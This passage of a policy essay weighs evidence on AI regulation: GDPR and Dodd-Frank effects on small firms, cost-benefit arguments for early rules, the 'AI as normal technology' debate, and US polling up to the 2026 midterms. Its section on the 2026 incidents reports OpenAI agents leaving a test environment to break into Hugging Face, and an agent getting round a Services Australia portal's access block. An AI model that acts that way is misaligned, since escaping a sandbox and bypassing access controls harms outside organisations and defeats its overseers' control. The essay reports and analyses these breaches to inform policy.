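Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store. They found that the GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to leave the store and halved the number of new ones in the following months. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021) compared venture investment in Europe and the United States and found that European startups raised less money after the law took effect than they otherwise would have. Chen, Frey and Presidente (2022) estimated that the law cut profits by 8 per cent on average at companies exposed to it, and by almost twice that at small technology companies. They found no significant effect on the largest technology companies.

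These studies used different data and found mostly similar results, so together they are fairly strong evidence that a broad technology law can favour large companies. They measure costs and market shares, but not whether Europeans gained enough privacy to make up for these effects. Some of the apps that disappeared may have misused people's data.

The GDPR's effect on small companies is much better evidence about an AI law like Colorado's than about SB 53. A two-person company with an app and a mailing list had to comply with the GDPR from its first day, but it could fine-tune open models for years without being covered by SB 53.

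### Dodd-Frank and community banks

McCune's figure of more than a thousand community banks closed since the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 is correct but low. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation counted about 7,660 insured banks and savings institutions at the end of 2010 and about 4,490 at the end of 2024. Most of the institutions that disappeared were small, and most merged with another bank instead of failing.

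But the FDIC had counted about 17,900 institutions in 1984. The total fell by roughly 3.2 per cent a year from then until the end of 2010, and by 3.7 per cent a year over the next 14 years. Dodd-Frank may have contributed to the slightly faster decline, but most of the decline after 2010 would have happened anyway if the earlier trend had continued. States and Congress had removed many restrictions on branches and mergers in the 1980s and 1990s, which made it easier for large banks to buy small ones.

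Lux and Greene (2015), in *The State and Fate of Community Banking*, make the best case for McCune's view. They found that community banks' share of American banking assets fell by 6 per cent in the four years before the act and by 12 per cent in roughly the four years after it, and they blame regulation for much of the difference. Their comparison cannot separate the act's effects from those of other changes after the financial crisis, such as very low interest rates, which reduce the profits of banks that earn most of their income from lending.

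Adams and Gramlich (2016) tried to separate these causes in *Where Are All the New Banks?* The number of new American banks had dropped from more than 100 a year before the 2008 financial crisis to almost none. Using data from 1976 to 2013, they estimated that the weak economy and low interest rates would have caused at least 75 per cent of the drop even without any change in regulation. That leaves at most a quarter for regulation and other causes, which is still a large enough share to matter to people who wanted to open a bank.

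Dodd-Frank also shows that a size threshold can protect small companies less than it seems to. Congress reserved some of the act's strictest rules for banks with more than $50 billion in assets, and regular supervision by the new consumer bureau for those with more than $10 billion. But small banks still had to follow many of the new mortgage rules because they also sold mortgages. The state AI safety laws, by contrast, apply to companies that train frontier models and not to those that sell products built on them, so a startup that uses a frontier model does not share its supplier's duties in the same way.

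## Whether it is safe to regulate only after harm

A frontier safety law that cost startups nothing could still be a mistake if government could safely wait to regulate until something went wrong. Adam Thierer thinks it usually can, and people who agree with him rely heavily on the history of the internet.

### The internet precedent

In July 1997 the Clinton administration published its Framework for Global Electronic Commerce. The White House wrote that "the private sector must continue to lead" and asked governments not to impose unnecessary rules, taxes or tariffs on online business. Officials expected business models to change so quickly that regulations would be out of date by the time they were enacted. Clinton told federal agencies to follow the same principles, according to the Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents (1997).

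The Framework left plenty of room for law. It called for strong copyright protection, uniform rules for online contracts and fair access to telecommunications networks. It supported government action against deceptive advertising, and officials warned that they would reconsider their approach if self-regulation failed to protect people's privacy. They were particularly worried about companies that collected information from children, and Congress passed a law on this the following year.

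Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996, prevents most lawsuits against websites over what their users post. A newspaper can be liable for printing a libellous letter, but a social network usually isn't liable for a user's libellous post. In Communications of the ACM, Thierer and Andrea O'Sullivan recommend keeping and extending such immunities.

The internet is an awkward precedent for regulating only after harm, because Section 230 kept many cases out of court. Thierer relies on courts to discipline careless companies, but when users harmed each other, websites often faced neither rules beforehand nor lawsuits afterwards. Their history therefore can't show whether lawsuits are a good substitute for safety rules.

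Other parts of the Communications Decency Act are better evidence for waiting to regulate. Congress made it a crime to show minors "indecent" material online, and in June 1997 the Supreme Court struck this down because it restricted too much lawful speech between adults. A reader of the politics newsletter Slow Boring argues that early regulators would have focused on what frightened people at the time, such as pornography and lost jobs. The reader thinks they would also have encouraged the features that later did the most damage, such as giving everyone a public voice in politics.

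### Whether light rules caused American success

Thierer and O'Sullivan credit the Clinton administration's policy in the 1990s with making American technology companies the most successful in the world, and say that stricter European countries lost talent. The Daily Economy's *Regulating AI Violates the Bourgeois Bargain* repeats the claim about Clinton's policy without data. The Clinton administration later judged its principles "durable", but it was assessing its own policy.

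Amazon, Yahoo and eBay started before 1996, so neither Section 230 nor the Framework can explain why their founders chose the United States, though both may have helped them grow. Section 230 probably mattered more to Facebook and YouTube, which depend on what users post. But American founders also had more venture capital, leading universities and a huge market with one main language. China produced Alibaba and Tencent despite tight government control of the internet, although the government kept out many of their foreign competitors. The studies of Europe's data protection law are better evidence that broad rules discourage new companies.

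Government also paid for much of the network that it later left to business. The Defense Department funded the internet's forerunner, and the National Science Foundation ran a main backbone until 1995. Tim Berners-Lee invented the web at CERN, which European governments fund. Marc Andreessen, who later co-founded a16z, helped write the first widely popular web browser at a federally funded centre at the University of Illinois. Voluntary bodies developed most of the common technical standards, which supports the case for self-regulation. One of them, the W3C, published a note on how well its work matched the Framework (W3C 1997).

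People also disagree about the harms of light regulation. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write that social media companies arguably gave safety too little weight and that regulators were slow to act. Investigators can usually trace the cause of a plane crash, but researchers still disagree about how much harm social media does. A government that waits for proof may wait for decades if the harm is spread thinly over millions of people.

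### When an early rule pays

Suppose a rule costs society C, including the value of any products it keeps off the market. Without the rule, a harm of size H would occur with probability p. The rule cuts that probability by a fraction e, so it prevents expected harm of e × p × H. An early rule is worth adopting when the expected harm it prevents is greater than C.

The table gives two invented examples, with all figures per year. One rule requires companies to check automated billing systems for errors they could later refund. The other requires developers to test whether a model could help someone start a pandemic.

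| | Billing errors | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Harm (H) | $100 million | $1 trillion |
| Probability without the rule (p) | 20% | 0.2% |
| Share of the risk removed (e) | 50% | 10% |
| Expected harm prevented (e × p × H) | $10 million | $200 million |
| Cost of the rule (C) | $20 million | $50 million |
| Probability at which the rule breaks even | 40% | 0.05% |

The billing rule costs twice as much as the harm it prevents, so the government should let customers claim refunds instead. The pandemic rule is worth four times its cost, although the harm is a hundred times less likely and the rule removes only a tenth of the risk.

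The result depends heavily on C. If the pandemic rule also delayed useful products worth $5 billion a year, it would be worthwhile only if the annual risk of a pandemic were above 5 per cent. Thierer's unseen losses therefore matter most for rules that hold products back, such as licences.

### What waiting can teach

Even a rule that passes this test may be worth postponing. Suppose the billing system has an even chance of being faulty, and a faulty one would cause $100 million of errors every year. If officials adopted the rule at once, it would prevent $25 million of expected harm each year at a cost of $20 million, a gain of $10 million over two years. If they instead waited a year to find out whether the system was faulty, they would adopt the rule only if it was, and gain $30 million in the second year. Since there is an even chance of this, waiting is worth $15 million on average,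 more than acting at once.

Regulators took roughly this approach to automated share trading. Narayanan and Kapoor point to the Flash Crash of May 2010, in which high-speed trading programs may have played a part. Prices recovered most of their losses the same day, and regulators then introduced new limits on trading during sudden falls.

A pandemic would not give officials the same chance to correct their mistake. In the example, a year's delay would save $50 million but add $200 million of expected harm, so officials would have to learn something worth more than $150 million to justify it. They might learn very little, because at a risk of 0.2 per cent a year they should expect 499 quiet years out of 500, and one quiet year would hardly change their estimate.

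Legislators have a reason to act early when a harm is irreversible, as a pandemic would be, because they can later repeal a rule that turns out to be unnecessary. This argument is weaker than it looks, because laws often outlast their purpose and a company that fails because of a bad rule may never reopen. An expiry date would help with outdated laws, but not with failed companies.

*Radical Optionality* makes a related case for building government's ability to regulate AI before anyone knows exactly which rules will be needed. It concedes to Thierer that governments have often regulated new technologies badly, but argues that "delay carries its own risks", even when uncertainty makes it tempting to wait. One of its assumptions is that there is a real chance AI will, within ten years, change society as much as the industrial revolution did, so someone who thinks that very unlikely has less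 reason to prepare now.

### Damages that nobody can pay

Thierer's approach depends on companies expecting to pay for the harm they cause. This works for the billing errors. But if a developer worth $10 billion helped cause a pandemic that did $1 trillion of damage, its owners could lose no more than $10 billion, or 1 per cent of the damage. If the annual risk were 0.2 per cent, the expected loss would be $2 billion a year for the public and $20 million a year for the owners. Spending $50 million a year to remove the risk would be a bargain for the public, but the owners would lose money by paying for it.

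The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1984 that safety rules have an advantage over liability when companies cannot pay for all the damage they cause or are likely to escape a lawsuit. Today's leading AI developers are worth far more than $10 billion, but their value would probably collapse if they caused a major disaster. The government could require them to buy insurance, but insurers' funds are limited too. Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would give more victims a right to sue, but it would not provide money to compensate them.

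Victims would also have to prove who was responsible. If a terrorist had used a chatbot, a textbook and an online forum, a court might never establish which of them made the attack possible. Narayanan and Kapoor think liability suits AI better than rules imposed before harm occurs, but they acknowledge that causation is hard to prove and that liability can discourage useful development.

### When nobody knows the probability

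The 0.2 per cent in the example is made up, and nobody has a reliable figure to replace it. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that forecasters have no past AI catastrophes to count and no precise model of how one would happen, so they rely on personal judgement. The resulting estimates often differ by a factor of ten or more.

An invented value of H can distort the calculation even more. Someone who values human survival at a billion billion dollars could justify the $50 million rule with a risk of only one in a billion, because even a 10 per cent cut in that risk would be worth $100 million. An opponent could reply that the rule has a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing an equally valuable discovery. With numbers that large, the result depends on which speculative scenario was added last.

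Legislators can limit this problem by using losses that have precedents, such as the trillions of dollars that Covid cost. They can also calculate the probability at which a rule breaks even, which is an annual risk of one in 2,000 for the pandemic rule. Judging whether the risk is higher than that is easier than estimating it exactly. But the calculation will not settle the argument if some experts put the risk at one in 100 and others at one in 100,000.

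The rule's effect is also uncertain. *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that governments are badly suited to managing AI risk because they tend to protect small, well-organised groups at everyone else's expense. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that some restrictions could make a catastrophe more likely. They also think a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of a belief that reasonable people can reject. This objection is stronger against a ban on open models than against a duty to report incidents.

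Not knowing p is a reason to favour rules that impose little burden and would be useful over a wide range of probabilities, and rules that produce better information. It is not automatically a reason to wait, because a decision to wait also relies on a guess that p is low enough.

### "AI as normal technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor make the most developed argument for preparing to absorb harm instead of controlling development. Their April 2025 essay compares AI with electricity, which took decades to change the economy because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers. They expect AI to change society at a similar pace, which would give people time to adapt, but they admit they cannot be certain of this.

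In their view, the main defences against misuse should be outside the model, an approach they call resilience. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information showing whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster, so email filters and staff training are more useful than a model that refuses to write it. To prevent biological attacks, they would screen orders for dangerous materials, which would also stop terrorists who had never used AI.

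They contrast it with "nonproliferation", limiting how many people can obtain powerful AI, for example through licences or bans on open models. They doubt that governments could enforce such limits for long, because the methods for building models are widely known and costs keep falling. If only a few companies had powerful models, a weakness in one model could affect thousands of products at once.

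Narayanan and Kapoor's approach is compatible with some frontier safety laws. They support transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, mandatory reporting of harmful incidents and protection for whistleblowers, all of which are in California's SB 53. The power to block models that Anthropic has proposed is much harder to reconcile with their approach.

Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the subject in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson agrees that AI will change employment slowly, but thinks it can develop dangerous abilities that surprise even its developers, and that government may need to keep some products off the market. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that slow adoption offers no protection from criminals, who don't have to reorganise a company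 before they attack. But they estimate that open models are only months behind the best closed ones, so restrictions would delay attackers by a few months at most. They would rather spend money on defences for schools, hospitals and power grids.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that evaluations before release could give defenders more time, and a few months could be valuable if used well. They also admit that American governments have neglected resilience because it requires many agencies to cooperate and Congress to pay. If Congress won't fund better security for hospitals, the choice may be between an imperfect rule on developers and no protection. In *AI as Normal Technology*, slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan was more optimistic about catastrophic risk: "We have work to do but we're on track."

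Critics also dispute the word "normal". *AI is Not Normal Technology*, on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes it like earlier technologies. A legal scholar's review in Jotwell adds that the argument does not apply to laws on present harms such as deepfakes. Government can also build resilience and regulate development at the same time. Lawfare points out that in aviation, which Amodei also takes as a model, government regulates pilots, maintenance and passengers as well as aircraft.

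### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The agents had left a closed test environment and entered Hugging Face's live systems, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. The evaluation group METR later found that about 700 agents had taken part.

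OpenAI then searched its records for similar behaviour and discovered an earlier break-in. In June, during an internal test, it had asked an agent to research public spending on medicines. The agent entered a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which administers Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. When the portal blocked access to some data, the agent got round the restriction. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from Australian parliamentary documents.

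| Date in Australia, 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff find the email | 84 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of it | 92 |
| 24 September | The government announces it | 97 |

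The harm was small. The agent saw unpublished health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. By comparison, an earlier cyberattack on the prescription service MediSecure exposed information about 12.9 million people, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

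The government's systems had not detected the breach. OpenAI told ITPro that it had needed the time between discovery and notification for "validating and investigating the facts". It later apologised and set up an Australian task force (The Queenslander, *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force*, 2026). A minister asked for the data to be moved from the old portal to a better protected one.

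OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee in October that the company now also watches models in real time during tests and gets an alert if they use the internet in unexpected ways. He said this had allowed it to tell the state of New South Wales about another unauthorised access within 48 hours. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) adds that Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of conversation records after the Hugging Face attack and found no similar cases on Australian sites.

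On 10 November Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, accepted all 18 recommendations of an official review. Jose reports that Albanese plans to create a regulator and make reporting of breaches compulsory, with legislation next year (*Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*). The review recommends only that officials "consider" reporting rules, and it sets no start date (EconoTimes, *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks*, 2026). The government has not published the review's findings, so outsiders can't judge how well the recommendations fit the failures (Bot Mutiny, *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes*, 2026).

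### What each side can claim from them

People who prefer to wait can fairly say that the Medicare breach did little damage, that OpenAI improved its monitoring without a new law, and that Australia can now write a rule for a problem it understands. Narayanan and Kapoor can add that a more secure portal would have helped against human hackers as well as AI agents.

Supporters of early rules can point out that both intrusions came from tests inside OpenAI. A law covering only how customers use AI, which a16z recommends, could have missed them. The breaches are also evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that risks arise mainly from deployment. They expected that if a system broke the law to complete a task, it would fail early tests and its developer would shut it down and redesign it. But these agents harmed outsiders during the tests, and OpenAI took almost eight weeks to notice the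 Medicare breach.

The legal response was also weak. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, and that OpenAI was not expected to face consequences. OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament that they decide for themselves whether to report such breaches, and that they would welcome a law that made reporting mandatory. OpenAI took 29 days to notify Australia after recording the breach, nearly twice the 15 days that SB 53 allows for a critical safety incident. But SB 53 would probably not have covered this breach, because nobody was hurt and the agent did not deceive OpenAI.

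Neither incident gives a value for p. An agent that reads files on an old government portal may be far from being able to disable a power grid, and later breaches may be serious even if the first was minor. There may also be cases that developers missed or kept quiet. People who want evidence of harm before they regulate therefore have a particular reason to support compulsory incident reports, since companies otherwise decide how much of that evidence others see.

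## Whether voters are divided or only politicians

Polls regularly find that most Americans in both parties want rules for AI, while the parties in Congress have moved apart on the issue. The contrast partly reflects a real difference between leaders and voters, but it also comes partly from comparing what politicians say and sponsor with how voters answer simple questions.

### Members of Congress and local officials

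In mid-2026 Anusha Mathur of NOTUS, a Washington news site, used public statements and bills to classify members of Congress by their attitude to AI. She found enough material on 256, a little under half of the total. Nearly 70 per cent of the Republicans were generally positive about AI, and nearly 60 per cent of the Democrats were generally critical. Fewer than 15 per cent of each party took the opposite view, and Mathur classed the rest as mixed.

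Mathur says her method was subjective. She usually counted members as critical if they had sponsored a bill for more safeguards or made a sceptical remark, and as positive if they wanted deregulation to help AI. She then emailed members to ask whether they agreed with their labels. Her first version had a dozen more Democrats in the critical group, but she moved them to mixed after their offices objected that the word "critical" was too simple. One was Dave Min of California, who had warned that AI could lead to a revolution and then sent a statement that also praised AI's innovations.

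If Mathur had left those Democrats where they were, nearly 70 per cent of their party would have been critical, and the two parties would have looked like mirror images. Only one Republican office asked for a change, from mixed to very positive. Mathur's party counts (134 Democrats, 118 Republicans and three independents) add up to 255, one short of her total, but this barely affects the percentages. A bigger limitation is that she could not classify half of Congress. Members who have said little about AI may have weaker views on it, so Congress as a whole may be less divided than her sample.

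Mathur's labels also describe attitudes to AI in general, so a senator who wants faster permits for power plants and data centres would probably count as positive even if they also wanted developers to test frontier models. None of the Republicans Mathur talked to opposed all regulation, and the two parties' averages on Newsweek's scale were close on safety and regulation. Her count is therefore good evidence that the parties feel differently about AI, but weaker evidence that they disagree about any particular safety duty.

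A few years earlier, local politicians from the two parties had been moving closer together on AI regulation. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected officials from counties, cities and townships in 2022 and 504 in 2023, before and after the release of ChatGPT. The share who agreed that AI "should be regulated by the government" rose from 75 to 84 per cent among Democrats and from 43 to 68 per cent among Republicans, which narrowed the gap from 32 points to 16.

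Republicans and Democrats among these officials had similar expectations about most of AI's risks and benefits, but Democrats were keener on most of the proposed policies, including rules to make AI systems safe, robust and fair. The state legislators surveyed in 2021 had shown the same pattern. Both surveys predate Trump's second term, so local Republicans may have adopted their party leaders' views since then. They may not have had firm views before, since 52 per cent of the officials in the local surveys felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI.

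### Where voters agree and where they differ

Polls find the least division when they ask about worry in general. In 2025 the Pew Research Center asked about 5,000 adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned, more excited, or equally both. *AI Is Shaping Up to Be America's Next Political Fault Line* (Urwin, 2026) reports that about half were more concerned than excited, and that the share was the same in both parties. In an October 2026 AP-NORC Center poll, 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing too fast (Scripps News, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026).

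In spring 2025, Gallup surveyed more than 3,000 adults with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group concerned with technology and national security. According to Urwin, 80 per cent wanted government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if they slowed AI development. Gallup put support at 88 per cent among Democrats and 79 per cent among Republicans.

An October 2026 poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos found larger differences, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The poll asked whether AI was good or bad for society and how high people rated several risks. The table below also includes a question on data centres from the energy news site Heatmap, reported in the consultancy Penta's *Both Parties Agree on AI, Just Not Why*, and one from the May 2026 Axios Harris poll, which mainly ranks companies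 by reputation.

| Opinion | Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI | Pew, 2025 | About half | About half | About 0 |
| AI will harm my career opportunities and wages | Axios Harris, 2026 | 40% | 32% | 8 |
| Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly | Gallup, 2025 | 88% | 79% | 9 |
| Support a national pause on data centres | Heatmap, 2026 | 66% | 55% | 11 |
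| High risk that people can't make decisions without AI | ABC/Post/Ipsos, 2026 | 68% | 55% | 13 |
| AI is bad for society | ABC/Post/Ipsos, 2026 | 63% | 47% | 16 |
| High risk of human extinction | ABC/Post/Ipsos, 2026 | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| High risk of greater economic inequality | ABC/Post/Ipsos, 2026 | 66% | 36% | 30 |

The widest gap is on inequality, which the parties argued about long before AI. Someone who already thinks the economy favours the rich will probably expect AI to make this worse. This fits the pattern Jacobson and colleagues describe among legislators.

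Democrats are more worried than Republicans about AI causing human extinction, but most people in both parties do not call the risk high. A person who puts the chance at 5 per cent might not call that high, but might still think it far too much to accept. Voters can also favour safety rules for other reasons. Nearly three-quarters of Americans, with majorities in both parties, see a high risk of AI hacking secure computers.

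According to Penta, the AI Policy Institute, which favours stronger regulation, found a 12-point gap between the parties on requiring a safety review before new AI models are released. The gap alone does not show whether most Democrats and most Republicans disagree. It could mean that 85 per cent of Democrats and 73 per cent of Republicans support the rule, or that 56 and 44 per cent do. A Republican politician who backed the rule would agree with most of his party's voters in the first case and disagree with most of them in the second.

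Penta's own figures hardly support its argument that the parties agree on physical questions, such as where to build a data centre, and divide on abstract ones, such as whom to trust. The partisan gaps it cites are 11 points on data centres and on who is to blame for electricity prices, 12 on safety reviews, 13 on trust in government to regulate AI, and 14 on worry about losing one's job. These gaps differ by at most three points, which is well within the uncertainty of comparing questions asked by different pollsters. In a poll with 350 respondents from each party, sampling error alone can move the gap by about seven points in either direction.

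Voters may have some common ground on AI's physical effects. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reports that a September poll by AP-NORC and the University of Chicago's Energy Policy Institute found that concern about AI's environmental impact had grown over the previous year. However, Newsweek found that the parties in Congress were furthest apart on data centres.

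### Trust in companies and use at work

Voters have divided faster over AI companies than over AI rules. In 2024, OpenAI's reputation score in the Axios Harris poll was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats. By 2026 the difference was 12 points, and Axios reports that gaps had also widened for Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok. Forty-four per cent of Republicans had become more positive about AI over the previous year, compared with 35 per cent of Democrats.

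Anthropic's gap was only 1 point. The company had angered the Trump administration earlier in the year by refusing to remove safeguards against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, while OpenAI had stayed close to the president, so people may be judging the companies partly by their relations with Trump. But one exception is weak evidence, and Anthropic may have a better product or better publicity. A 12-point gap in OpenAI's reputation also doesn't mean a 12-point gap in support for regulating it, since a person can admire a company and still want the government to inspect it.

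Trust seems to affect support for rules. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) used a 2023 national survey and found that people who trusted government more were more likely to favour slowing AI down or banning some of it, while those who trusted AI companies more were less likely to. If Republicans now trust most AI companies more than Democrats do, the parties may come to disagree more about regulation too. But Republicans may also trust the federal government more when their own party runs it, which would tend to raise their support for regulation.

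Differences in AI use have less to do with politics. In *The Politics of AI*, Bloom and Makridis (2026) used Gallup's panel of American workers and found that 30.1 per cent of Democrats used AI frequently at work in early 2026, compared with 25 per cent of Republicans. When they compared people with the same level of education, the difference was no longer statistically significant. When they also took account of occupation and industry, Republicans used AI slightly more than Democrats.

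Differences in education can look like a partisan divide. Suppose 40 per cent of graduates and 20 per cent of other workers use AI often, whichever party they support. If half of Democrats and a quarter of Republicans are graduates, 30 per cent of Democrats and 25 per cent of Republicans will be frequent users, even though a Democrat and a Republican with the same education are equally likely to use AI often.

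Education and occupation did not explain every difference between the parties. Through 2025, Democrats and Republicans in the panel saw about the same risk of losing their jobs to AI, but by early 2026 a gap of 4.2 points had opened. Bloom and Makridis suggest that beliefs may be starting to divide faster than behaviour. The gap is small and recent, but a survey that has followed the subject over time is better evidence of change than two unrelated polls.

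### Other countries

AI regulation does not seem to be naturally a left-wing cause. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) analysed a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. People in every country supported regulation, and support was among the highest in the United States. Across the seven countries, people on the left and right did not differ significantly in their views on regulation after the researchers controlled for factors such as age, education and how risky people thought AI was.

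They also ran an experiment in which people chose between two imaginary plans for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or war. Each plan randomly put safety or innovation first, put government or companies in charge, and set national or international rules. Plans that put safety first did better by 12 percentage points, about four times the effect of either of the other two features. Americans preferred safety to innovation and government to companies, but had no clear preference between national and international rules.

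Perceived risk mattered more than ideology. People who thought AI was risky or unpredictable, or expected it to affect them personally, leaned more strongly towards safety. People with high incomes, degrees and professional jobs cared less about safety, though they were more supportive of government control than others. If American politicians and donors resemble this group, they may give safety less weight than voters do, for reasons other than party.

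The study found no ideological divide across seven countries, but there could still be one in the United States. Left and right mean different things in China and Brazil, and Americans with moderate views can still be loyal partisans. The study's three topics also do not include the prevention of catastrophic risk by frontier developers. Still, the study suggests that AI regulation does not inevitably divide people the way it has divided American politicians.

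### How a question can create agreement

Lundgren and Tallberg measured general support by asking people how strongly they agreed or disagreed that AI "requires regulation". Some people tend to agree with almost any reasonable statement, and this one mentions no drawbacks of regulation. It also doesn't define "regulation". A voter who wants to jail makers of sexual deepfakes and one who wants to require licenses for frontier AI developers can both agree with it, though they may oppose each other's laws.

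When their experiment forced people to choose, the consensus looked weaker. Plans that put safety first had a 12-point advantage, with people picking them about 56 per cent of the time and plans that put innovation first about 44 per cent of the time. That is a clear preference, but not near-unanimity. People also gave fairly good ratings to the plans they liked less, which suggests that many want some kind of regulation and don't much mind which.

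Gallup's question is better than simply asking people whether they agree, because it includes slower development. But it was about keeping rules, and in 2025 the federal government had few binding rules on frontier models. People often prefer to leave protections in place, so Gallup might have found less support for creating new ones. The question also left out China and startups, which opponents would bring up in any campaign. In the fairly worded poll on SB 1047, 62 per cent were in favour, which is solid support for a specific frontier safety law but well below 80 per cent.

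Even questions on the same subject can produce different party gaps. Reuters and Ipsos found a 14-point gap on worry about losing one's own job, the Axios Harris poll found an 8-point gap on expected harm to career opportunities and wages, and Bloom and Makridis found a 4.2-point gap on the risk of displacement, among workers only. Someone could therefore support or dispute the claim that fears about AI and jobs are partisan by choosing which figure to quote.

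### Issues that voters rarely think about

Most voters had higher priorities than AI in 2026. In a July survey of 1,100 likely voters, the four leading issues were threats to democracy, the economy, immigration and health care, which together accounted for 84 per cent of answers, according to Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026). In an NBC poll in October, 3 per cent of voters named AI data centres as the most important issue. Even fewer would probably have named frontier safety on its own.

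When an issue has low salience, meaning that people rarely think about it, agreement can look firmer than it is. A voter who has never thought about audits of AI models hears the word "safety" and says she supports them. She may not have heard that audits cost money or that her party's leaders oppose them. If the issue became prominent, she would hear both and might change her mind. Ordinary polls only record opinions before anybody has tried hard to change them, but experiments that tell people where their party stands can test directly whether their support holds.

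It also helps explain how politicians can divide over something on which voters agree. A senator who votes against a popular safety bill loses little if hardly anyone chooses a candidate because of it, and may gain more from donors, activists or a president who care a great deal about it. In a September 2026 New York Times/Siena poll, voters trusted Republicans slightly more than Democrats to handle AI (Rothschild, 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*). Republican members of Congress had not obviously lost support for being the less critical party.

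### The November exit polls

The exit polls two months later seemed to show otherwise. In NBC's poll, a majority of voters called AI data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, and that large majorities opposed having one in their community.

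The two reports probably don't independently confirm each other. The research company SSRS polled voters jointly for NBC, CBS and four other news organisations in 2025, as CBS News explained at the time, and it polled tens of thousands of voters for several outlets in 2026. NPR's *Here's how some key demographic groups voted in the midterms* (2026) reports a margin of error of 0.6 points for the 2026 poll. A sample this large measures very precisely how people answered, but it can't show whether they would have voted differently if nobody had mentioned data centres.

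The 3 per cent in October and the majority in November are compatible because the questions differed. A voter can name only one most important issue but can call prices, health care, Trump and data centres all major factors. CNN's exit poll asked for a single top concern, and AI was not among the six leading answers, which accounted for all respondents: 39 per cent chose the economy, 32 per cent democracy, 14 per cent immigration, 8 per cent health care, 4 per cent foreign policy and 3 per cent crime, according to The Blaze's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026).

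Voters who call data centres a major factor would also not necessarily have voted differently without them. Suppose 60 out of 100 voters call them a major factor, and 39 of those 60 vote for Democrats. If 38 of the 39 would have voted for Democrats anyway, data centres changed only one vote. The exit poll would look the same if they had changed ten. Voters also tend to explain a choice after making it, and a Democrat who had heard her candidate attack data centres all autumn could easily name them as her reason.

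Opposition to Trump and the state of the economy were strong rival explanations. About 4 in 10 voters wanted to express opposition to Trump, according to the AP's poll of about 80,000 voters, reported in Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026). CBS News (2026) reported that voters who thought the economy was bad, or whose finances had worsened, favoured Democrats. Many of these voters probably also disliked data centres, especially if they blamed data centres for their electricity bills. Simply comparing how opponents and supporters of data centres voted would therefore attribute to data centres votes that people cast because of prices or Trump.

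Most people who opposed data centres voted for Democrats, but most Republicans also opposed data centres and mainly stayed with their party. Christian Britschgi reports in Reason that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertisements tended to do worse than those who did not. He argues that Democrats had less to gain from the subject because Republican candidates had also turned against data centres. That is possible, but Democrats may also have run those advertisements in harder races. To separate these effects, researchers would need to interview the same voters before and after the campaign, or compare similar districts where candidates took different positions.

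Local ballots are better evidence of what voters wanted, because people could vote on data centres without choosing a party. Reason counted 41 local measures on data centres in November, mostly bans, pauses and zoning limits, and opponents of data centres won all but two. But the places that held these votes were not a random sample of the country, and none of the votes was about whether a frontier developer should publish a safety plan.

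## What campaign money changed

Few voters chose a candidate because of AI safety in 2026, but two groups of wealthy donors did. One wanted a single federal framework to replace state AI laws, and the other wanted stricter rules. Together they spent more than $100 million on the elections.

### The two networks

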